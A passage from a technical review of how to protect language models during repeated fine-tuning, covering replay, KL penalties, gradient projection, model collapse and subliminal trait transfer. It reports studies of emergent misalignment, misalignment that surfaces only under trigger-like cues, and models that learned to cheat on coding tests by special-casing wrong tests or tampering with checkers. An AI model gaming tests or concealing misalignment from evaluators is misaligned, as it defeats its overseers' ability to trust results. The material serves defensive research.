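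A commenter on the post asked why mixing and the KL penalty should differ so much. The commenter reasoned that if the reference model had written the HHH answers, the penalty should have much the same effect as mixing in more of those examples. The team replied that the answers came from elsewhere, so mixing, unlike the penalty, taught the model the habits of that dataset. The dataset also consisted of paired answers, and some of the preferred ones were better than the alternative but still not good. This may be why DPO, which uses both answers, did well with the same data. The team agreed that the experiment should be repeated with answers from the reference model.

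#### How related the examples must be

The protective examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, but those on more distant subjects did not.

Azarbal and colleagues showed the pattern more clearly in a toy experiment. They taught a Gemma model to assign a colour to a point on a plane, given the point and a trigger word. The words came from seven categories, including foods, animals, emotions and random strings. They then reversed the colours only for positive-emotion words, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

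Adding one word from another category, such as a food, to the new training data restored the right answers for that word but not for others in its category. Adding five words raised accuracy across that category and, for most categories, in others too. Negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the reversed category, recovered slowest, and adding them rarely helped other categories. Random strings recovered most easily, and adding just one restored much of the accuracy on the others.

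Protective examples therefore need to resemble the behaviour at risk, and behaviour close to the new task needs the most examples. A developer who teaches a model to agree with correct sums should include examples of users giving incorrect sums, not just examples of users naming the wrong capital city.

### Comparing safeguards

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. The company wants to prevent broad misalignment without stopping customers from teaching unusual tasks. The team used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on four kinds of subtly harmful answer: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Their main safeguards were:

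- a KL penalty on the new training examples, with a weight of 0.1;
- persona vectors, which push the model's internal states in an "evil" direction during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way;
- inoculation prompting, which puts an instruction to be evil in the system prompt during training, so that the model associates the bad answers with that instruction;
- random interleaving, which is replay of harmless conversations from a public dataset, equal to 5% of the new data;
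- selected interleaving, which chooses those conversations by a score;
- on-policy interleaving, which uses random requests from the same dataset but has the original model answer them.

Despite its name, on-policy interleaving is a form of self-generated replay.

For selected interleaving, the score of an answer is

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_0}{L_0+\varepsilon}$$

where L₀ is the original model's average loss per token on the answer, L_mis is the average for several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. A high score marks an answer that is much less likely under the misaligned models. None of these models had trained on the dataset under test. Refusals scored highest, but training on them made answers to general questions less coherent, so the team filtered them out.

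To measure emergent misalignment, the team asked eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. The table shows the published results as percentages, averaged over the four datasets. "Harm in trained field" is the share of misaligned answers on the subject of the training data, a measure of how much of that data the model learned.

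| Safeguard | Misaligned, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Harm in trained field, 7B | Misaligned, 32B | Incoherent, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 7.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
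| On-policy interleaving | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The KL penalty and persona vectors nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but also prevented much of the learning of the narrow task. Interleaving left that learning intact in the smaller model. Kaczér and colleagues recommend selected interleaving, which was the best interleaving method for the smaller model. For the larger model, it beat random interleaving by less than a point, and each result comes from a single run.

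An experiment with on-policy interleaving partly answers the commenter's question about mixing. When the interleaved answers came from the original model instead of the public dataset, misalignment hardly changed, but the share of the larger model's answers that were incoherent fell from 7.4% to 1.8%.

The selected data contains no obvious refusals, so it does not directly train the model to refuse, and the misalignment questions do not test for refusal. A company using this method should also replay examples of refusals and measure refusal separately.

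### When a KL penalty blocks learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tested the safeguards on harmless tasks. In one, the model simplified algebraic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings. After ordinary SFT, the model scored between 30% and 38% on the three swapped versions. With the KL penalty, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. The other safeguards did not hurt learning on this task.

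The penalty did no such harm when the model was trained to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got no answers exactly right, compared with 41.6% after ordinary SFT and 44.6% after SFT with the penalty.

The likely reason is that only the arithmetic task contradicts the original model's confident predictions. If a plus sign now means multiplication, the right answer to 3 + 4 is 12, but the original model gives nearly all the probability to 7. The SFT loss pulls towards 12 and the penalty pulls back towards 7 at the token that decides the score. In the Faroese task, the answer is a phrase from the passage. The original model may not know which phrase to copy, or may answer in the wrong form, but it probably has no strong preference for a particular wrong answer, so the penalty leaves more room to learn the right one.

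Even so, a score of zero is surprising. A forward KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 would still leave at least 91% of the target on the new answer, by the blended-target formula in the section on losses. The penalty may have been much stronger than its nominal weight suggests, for instance if the program summed it over tokens.

Persona vectors had a different weakness, which appeared in reinforcement learning. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on school mathematics, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a safeguard and to 88% with a KL penalty, but fell to 38% with the persona vector at the strength used in the main tests. The model learns from answers it writes itself during this training, and the vector probably made those answers worse.

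### Why misalignment spreads

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why misalignment spreads from one field to others. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, a model's weights need to change less for it to become misaligned in general than in one field only, and the general solution is also more stable.

The general solution can also fit the training data better. A narrowly misaligned model has to distinguish medical questions from others. Suppose it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 98 of 100 training questions, but misclassifies the other two, which are about diet, as ordinary conversation and gives the bad answer only 0.01. Suppose also that a generally misaligned model gives the bad answer 0.9 on all 100. The narrow model has the higher average probability, but its average loss is 0.14, compared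 with 0.11 for the general model, because the loss rises steeply as a probability approaches zero.

A KL penalty on unrelated prompts can reverse this order, because only the general model has changed its answers there. In the example, the narrow solution becomes the better one if the penalty is about 0.04 larger for the general model. When the penalty ends, the general solution is again the better fit, and further training on the same data moves the model towards it. Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment spread after very little training without the penalty. A developer should therefore keep the penalty on for the whole run, and test again if anyone later trains the model without it.

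Changing the training schedule is unlikely to solve the problem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong runs that kept better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. Betley and colleagues concluded that stopping early is not a simple fix either.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Replay can also make a model behave well only in situations that resemble the replay data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

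Mixing insecure code with HHH conversations had a similar result. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. Instructing it in the system prompt to answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only 20% of the data. Training on HHH conversations after the insecure code also left some misalignment in prompts that resembled code, even after 10,000 conversations.

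Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Harmless system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring out the bad behaviour, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers tended to reduce this effect but did not remove it.

These safeguards still usually lowered misalignment when the prompt contained such cues. But a clean result on standard questions is weak evidence that the model is safe. A developer should also ask the test questions in the format and vocabulary of the new training data. For the Verilog company, that would mean putting ordinary questions, and some harmful requests, inside circuit-design prompts.

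### Projecting away harmful updates

Gradient projection changes the update instead of the data. Let g be the gradient of the new loss and h the gradient of the loss on a set of safety examples. If their dot product is negative, the two losses conflict, and the method replaces g with

$$g'=g-\frac{g^{\top}h}{\lVert h\rVert^{2}}\,h$$

For example, if g = (3, −4) and h = (1, 2), the dot product is −5 and g′ is (4, −2). Since g′ is at right angles to h, a small step along g′ leaves the safety loss unchanged.

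*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared A-GEM, a projection method, with several alternatives. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then used LoRA to teach it school mathematics. Methods that needed safety examples used 250, equal to 5% of the new data. In some runs, the researchers replaced a tenth of the new data with harmful examples.

| Method | Harmful answers, clean data | Harmful answers, 10% harmful data | Mathematics, 10% harmful data |
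|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 | 76.7 | 22.4 |
| Mixing in safety examples | not tested | 5.8 | 21.4 |
| Replay with stored predictions | 0.5 | 2.3 | 20.8 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Safe LoRA | not tested | 24.4 | 23.0 |

Dark experience replay, which replays examples with stored predictions, was the most reliable. It keeps the model's token scores close to those the safety-trained model gave on the same examples, so it resembles a KL penalty on replay data. But after fine-tuning on the partly harmful data with this method, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary SFT. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a model that has stopped refusing anything won't refuse harmless requests either.

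A-GEM stops the new gradient from raising the safety loss but doesn't train the model to lower it. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) do both by using the update g′ + ρh, where ρ is a weight and h is computed from a KL penalty on the safety examples. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using 100 safety examples. When a quarter of the new data was harmful, 4.2% of the model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 53.8% after ordinary SFT and 37.5% when they only mixed in the safety examples. Accuracy on the reviews was about the same in all three cases.

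The KL penalty seems to account for much of this. With only ten safety examples, Yi and colleagues found that 4.6% of answers were unsafe with the penalty, compared with 31.5% with the ordinary loss. The full method used nearly four times as many gigabyte-hours of GPU memory as SFT. The study measured unsafe answers and task accuracy, neither of which would reveal over-refusal.

Projection helps less when the new data is harmless. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict between the two gradients in that case, yet harmless data can still destroy refusals, as the 100 Alpaca examples did. The guarantee also holds only for small steps and only for the safety examples in use. Adam weakens it further by rescaling the update, which is then no longer exactly at right angles to h.

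Safe LoRA needs no safety examples and is applied after training, so it is easy to try on an existing adapter. It assumes that the weight difference between a chat model and its base model points towards safe behaviour. This is plausible for refusals, which base models mostly lack. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that the assumption fails for sycophancy, because turning a base model into a chat model probably makes it more sycophantic.

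## Repeated rounds, errors and unwanted traits in self-generated data

Most of the experiments so far involved a single round of fine-tuning, but a company may update its model every month. If the company generates new replay text before each update, it has to choose which version of the model to use. The original model never learned what the later updates taught, so its text cannot protect that material. The latest version did learn that material, but it also carries any damage from the earlier updates.

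Using the latest version as the reference can also let small losses add up over repeated rounds. Replay corrects a model only when the model differs from the reference. If the company replaces the reference after every update, the KL penalty starts each round at zero and does not pull the model back towards the original, however far it has moved.

### One hundred tasks in a row

Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of their three types of method (data, function and weight, introduced in the first section) over 100 rounds. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on three separate series of 100 tasks each: random pairs of symbols, invented facts, and real questions that the model had failed to answer in five attempts. Each task had 50 or 100 questions, and the model trained on each question ten times. The final test repeated all the questions in the same words, so it measured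 recall, not whether the model could use what it had learned.

The team tried every combination of four measures:

- replay of 300 sequences, which the latest version wrote before each new task;
- a KL penalty on the new task's examples, with the latest version as the reference;
- synaptic intelligence, a relative of elastic weight consolidation that rates a weight as important if changing it lowered the loss during earlier training;
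- merged LoRA, which adds each finished adapter to the model's main weights and starts a new one, whereas shared LoRA keeps training the same adapter.

The model generated the replay sequences from a single special token, at temperature 1.5 and top-p 0.9. Every training example had started with that token, so the output resembled the earlier tasks. The team trained the model on these sequences with a KL penalty and discarded them after each round. The table shows the percentage of all answers the model could still recall after the last task.

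| Measures | Symbols | Invented facts | Real questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (shared LoRA) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Merged LoRA | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Replay and merged LoRA | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 | 32.4 |
| Replay, merged LoRA and synaptic intelligence | 15.7 | 41.2 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| All four | 18.5 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 34.9 |

Zhang and colleagues prefer the combination of all four because it was the only one to rank in the top three on every series. Leaving out the KL penalty on new examples gave a higher average, but results varied so much between repeated runs that the last three rows are hard to rank.

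Replay and merged LoRA had the largest effects. Averaged over all combinations of the other measures, replay raised recall by 9.5 to 19.3 points and merging raised it by 5.9 to 20.5. On the real questions, using both raised recall by 46.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the sum of their separate gains. One likely reason is that shared LoRA has to fit all 100 tasks into the same small matrices, while merging gives each task new ones. Merging can interfere with synaptic intelligence, because the stored importance values then refer to adapter matrices that no longer exist. On the symbol pairs, these two measures worked less well together than their separate effects would suggest.

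The team also measured a half-life, the number of later tasks after which recall of a task fell below half its starting level. With ordinary training it was one or two tasks. The best single measure on each of the three series raised it to 4, 6 and 11, and all four measures together raised it to 19, 32 and 32. Recall still declined with age in every case, which is unsurprising given how little the model replayed. Even if each of the 300 replay sequences had contained a different correct pair, they would have covered only 3% of the 9,900 pairs the model had learned before the last symbol task.

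After 100 tasks with merged LoRA, the models had lost most of their general ability. The original model averaged 69.4% on four tests of mathematics and knowledge, compared with about 13% for the models trained on invented facts or real questions and below 8% for the one trained on symbols. The symbol-trained model scored close to chance on multiple-choice knowledge questions even when the team took its answer directly from its output probabilities, so badly formatted answers do not explain the whole loss. O-LoRA, which keeps a separate adapter for each task and discourages overlap between them, averaged 26.8% after the invented facts and 28.8% after the real questions.

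The setup gave general ability little protection. The model learned its first task without replay or penalties, so every later reference model had already changed. The replay text also imitated the question-and-answer tasks instead of covering mathematics or ordinary writing. A developer who wants to preserve both old and new abilities could keep two replay sets. The original model would write the first set, and every round would train on it with the original model's predictions as the target. The latest version would write the second set, to protect what the updates had taught. Zhang and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

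### How errors build up

The simplest error is that rare behaviour may not appear in the replay text at all. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction f of the model's samples, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is

$$P(\text{missing})=(1-f)^n\approx e^{-fn}$$

| Frequency of the behaviour | 300 samples | 3,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
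| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5.0% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5.0% |

If a behaviour appears in a fraction f of samples, a developer needs about 3/f samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This is a minimum, because one example is rarely enough to protect a behaviour.

Repeated rounds make a rare behaviour more likely to disappear. Suppose each new version is trained on 300 samples from the version before and reproduces their frequencies exactly. A behaviour that starts at 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of disappearing in the first round. If it survives, it may be down to one or two examples, which the next round can easily miss. By the tenth round, the chance that it has disappeared is about 60%. The loss is less severe in real fine-tuning, because each version starts from the previous one's weights and can keep behaviour that was missing from the samples.

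Sampling settings that favour likely text make the loss of less likely text systematic. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and each version learns the distribution of its replay text exactly, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces the second token's probability to 4.2% after one round, 1.1% after two and 0.2% after three. Top-k or top-p sampling can remove it in a single round.

A KL penalty avoids this particular effect, but rehearsal still leaves out unlikely kinds of text. This may explain what Zhang and colleagues found when they lowered the sampling temperature from 1.5 to 0.7 for one of their combinations. Average recall barely changed, going from 20.8% to 21.2%, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 2.1 points to 7.9. One low-temperature run reached 30.3% and the other two about 17%. According to the team, low-temperature replay covers only a few kinds of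 text, so the result depends on which ones it includes.

Mistakes can also become training targets. Suppose a company's office is in Leeds, but the latest version of the model answers "London" 55% of the time and "Leeds" 45% when asked where it is. Greedy decoding would produce "London" in every replay answer, and a hard-target loss would then train the model to be wrong every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would keep the error rate near 55% on average. Neither decoding method would correct the error, because replay contains no information about where the office is.

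### Model collapse and keeping the original data

Researchers call the extreme form of this process model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They traced collapse to three sources of error: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training. Rare events tend to disappear first. Even if finite sampling is the only source of error, a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, eventually produces the same output every time.

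In their language-model experiment, they fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter OPT model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next model on that dataset. They repeated this for nine generations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. When later generations saw none of the original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original data stayed in each round, performance declined only slightly. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the generation method itself excluded some unlikely text.

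Later work disputed how far these results apply. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. They argue that the worst forecasts depend on developers deleting all earlier data after every round, which is unrealistic for the pretraining of large models. They still regard the loss of rare data as a real threat. Their objection is weaker for replay, because a developer who samples only from the latest version and discards the text after each round recreates the conditions of those experiments.

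Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing data with accumulating it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained a new small language model on children's stories in each round. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, the loss on real stories kept rising, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When they added the new stories to all the earlier data, including the originals, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger dataset explained only part of the benefit, since the loss still rose, though more slowly, when they used an equally large dataset of purely generated stories.

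A simple linear model shows why accumulating data helps. If each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulates, the text from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it is added, and it adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error never exceeds 1.65 times the error from the first round, however many rounds follow. Neural networks may not behave this well. Image models in the same study still got worse when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when it was replaced.

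*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data limits collapse in several other kinds of model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the same loop can arise when developers repeatedly fine-tune a pretrained model on generated text, and warns that recovery after a collapse is nearly impossible. The practical danger is smaller for someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model and keeps the original weights, because they can usually go back to them.

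Developers can replay text sampled from the untouched original model instead of the original data. This text contains the model's errors, but they do not grow from round to round. It also takes little storage, about 20 megabytes for 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each. Developers should also store the training examples from each update, where privacy rules and licences allow it, and generate replay text only for material that is no longer available.

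### Traits that filtering can miss

Replay preserves a model's faults as well as its strengths. If a developer sampled replay text from one of the AuditBench models that kept mentioning PRISM-4, training on that text would reinforce the leak. Filtering out visible faults is worthwhile because even a few bad examples can matter. Lu Wang and colleagues (2026) report that models learned to cheat on their number puzzle, Countdown-Code, by tampering with the program that checked the answers, when only a small fraction of the SFT data showed such cheating. However, a model can pass on traits through text that shows no sign of them.

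In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that doesn't explicitly refer to it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the first demonstration, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A teacher model that preferred a particular animal generated data, and the researchers removed all explicit references to the animal. A student model trained on the remaining data, such as sequences of numbers, came to prefer the same animal. The researchers found no transfer when the teacher and student had started from different random weights.

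The approximation for KL divergence behind elastic weight consolidation helps explain why shared weights matter. Suppose the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave it the trait. The forward KL divergence between them is then about ½ΔᵀFΔ, with F now measured on the training text. One gradient step that reduces this divergence moves the student by ηFΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

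$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta F\Delta)=\eta\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\ \ge\ 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The student can acquire the trait along with the rest of the change, although the formula does not guarantee it.

Tang and colleagues found that preferences can transfer from teacher to student without shared weights, but that shared weights make the transfer much stronger. They trained 160-million-parameter Pythia models on numbers from teachers with various preferences. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than any control model after training, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% of students had a stronger preference than every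 control, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

Abilities can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far below its teacher. A Nemotron model trained on the same answers did not improve. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students can also acquire preferences that are similar to the teacher's but not the same.

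Reading the samples one at a time may not reveal such a signal. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a teacher's sequences with one drawn at random according to the same overall frequencies. The scrambled sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A KL loss can also carry traits. In another experiment, the students wrote the text themselves and learned from the teacher's probabilities. They picked up the teacher's preference even though the team had screened the text for animal words.

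When a model writes its own replay text, teacher and student share their weights, which is when traits transfer most easily. This is mostly welcome if the original model writes the text, because the text carries only traits the model already had and may help preserve dispositions that never appear in it. Replay text from later versions is riskier. If the third update accidentally makes the model sycophantic, replay from that version could carry the sycophancy into the fourth, or into a fresh copy of the original model, even after the developer has deleted every sycophantic answer. When an update is found to be faulty, the safest course is to discard all the replay text that version wrote.

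### The influence of the sampling prompt

A temporary instruction can leave similar traces. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct solution would fail the wrong test, but a model could cheat by adding a special case to its program to pass it.

The experiment went as follows:

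1. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
2. The team sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats with the help of a judge model and manual checks.
3. They trained GPT-4o mini on the 146 honest answers that remained, but left out the system prompt.

After training, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the team kept the system prompt in the training data, training on the same answers made the model cheat less.

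Much of the influence seems to have come from the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. The model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning for half of the answers, and stated an intention to pass them for 32%. For some answers, it considered a special case before writing a correct program. Training without the system prompt taught the model to think about passing the tests even when it wasn't asked to.

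Subliminal learning alone cannot explain the result, because the data also affected other models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often, cheated less, but still more than they would have if the system prompt had stayed in the data. The team tested only this kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the effect came from the programs or the reasoning.

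The same mismatch can arise when a developer collects replay data. Suppose the developer wants more examples of refusals, so it samples answers using a system prompt that calls for extra caution, then leaves this prompt out of the training data. The model would learn to be more cautious by default, which changes its behaviour instead of preserving it. A KL penalty has the same problem if the reference model is given a system prompt that the trained model is not. For replay, both models should get the system prompt that the product uses.

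Rewriting self-distillation and on-policy self-distillation create such a mismatch on purpose, by showing the model an example answer that it won't have later. Anything else in that prompt can also affect the model, so developers should leave out anything they don't want it to learn.

### Whether a model learns to imitate AI systems

An older argument concerns base models used to predict what people would write. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that fine-tuning such a model on its own outputs makes it more likely to predict the writing of AI systems instead, and that it might start predicting itself. If it did, several different behaviours could be self-consistent, and early guesses about what the model will become could be partly self-fulfilling.

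None of the experiments above tested this, and it is probably a minor concern for one round of replay. On exact samples from the reference model, the average gradient is zero until the model starts to change, so replay by itself does not systematically push the model towards imitating an AI. A chat model has also already learned to write as an AI assistant. The concern is greater for a base model that goes through many rounds, each with the latest version as the reference. Every version fits its own output perfectly, so the replay loss cannot reveal drift away from human writing, but regular tests on human-written text would.

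### Checking the samples

The first check is to record the model version that produced each sample, the full prompt with its template and system prompt, the sampling settings and any filter. The developer can then automatically compare the sampling prompt with the training prompt, and can find and remove all the text from a model version that turns out to be faulty.

Next, the developer should count how often each important behaviour appears, such as refusals, answers in each supported language, and answers in reasoning mode. They should do this before and after filtering, and compare both sets of counts with those from the original model. A filter that removes 5% of all samples but 60% of the refusals needs to change.

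Counting outputs by category can miss changes within a category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained small image models on a mixture of real pictures and the previous model's output, some of it with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. Similarly, the number of refusals from a language model could hold steady while vague or partial refusals replaced clear ones. Someone should therefore read examples from each category alongside examples from the original model.

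The reader should look at the reasoning as well as the final answer, and check facts or run code where possible. By the formula above, finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen samples makes it likely that the true error rate is below 1%. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes two automatic options. A second model can score the samples, or expert rules can correct them before reuse. Both improve quality but move the data away from the model's own distribution, so the developer should repeat the counts afterwards.

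Hidden traits are harder to find. If a later version of the model wrote the text, the developer can compare the probabilities that it and the original model assign to each token, and inspect the places where they differ most. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that subliminal learning depends largely on a few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking those positions mostly stopped the traits from transferring.

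A small trial run tests for such traits more directly. The developer trains one copy of the original model on the new replay text alone and a second copy on the same amount of text from the original model, with the same loss and settings. The developer then runs the full test suite on both copies, including questions about tone, honesty and preferences. The second copy is a control, because training on a model's own samples can cause some damage by itself. Any clear difference between the two copies comes from what the later version added to the text, whether or not a reader could see it.

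After each round, the developer should compare the new model with the original as well as with the previous version. If the developer compared each version only with the one before, a model that lost one point per round would pass a two-point limit every time, but after ten rounds it would have lost ten points.
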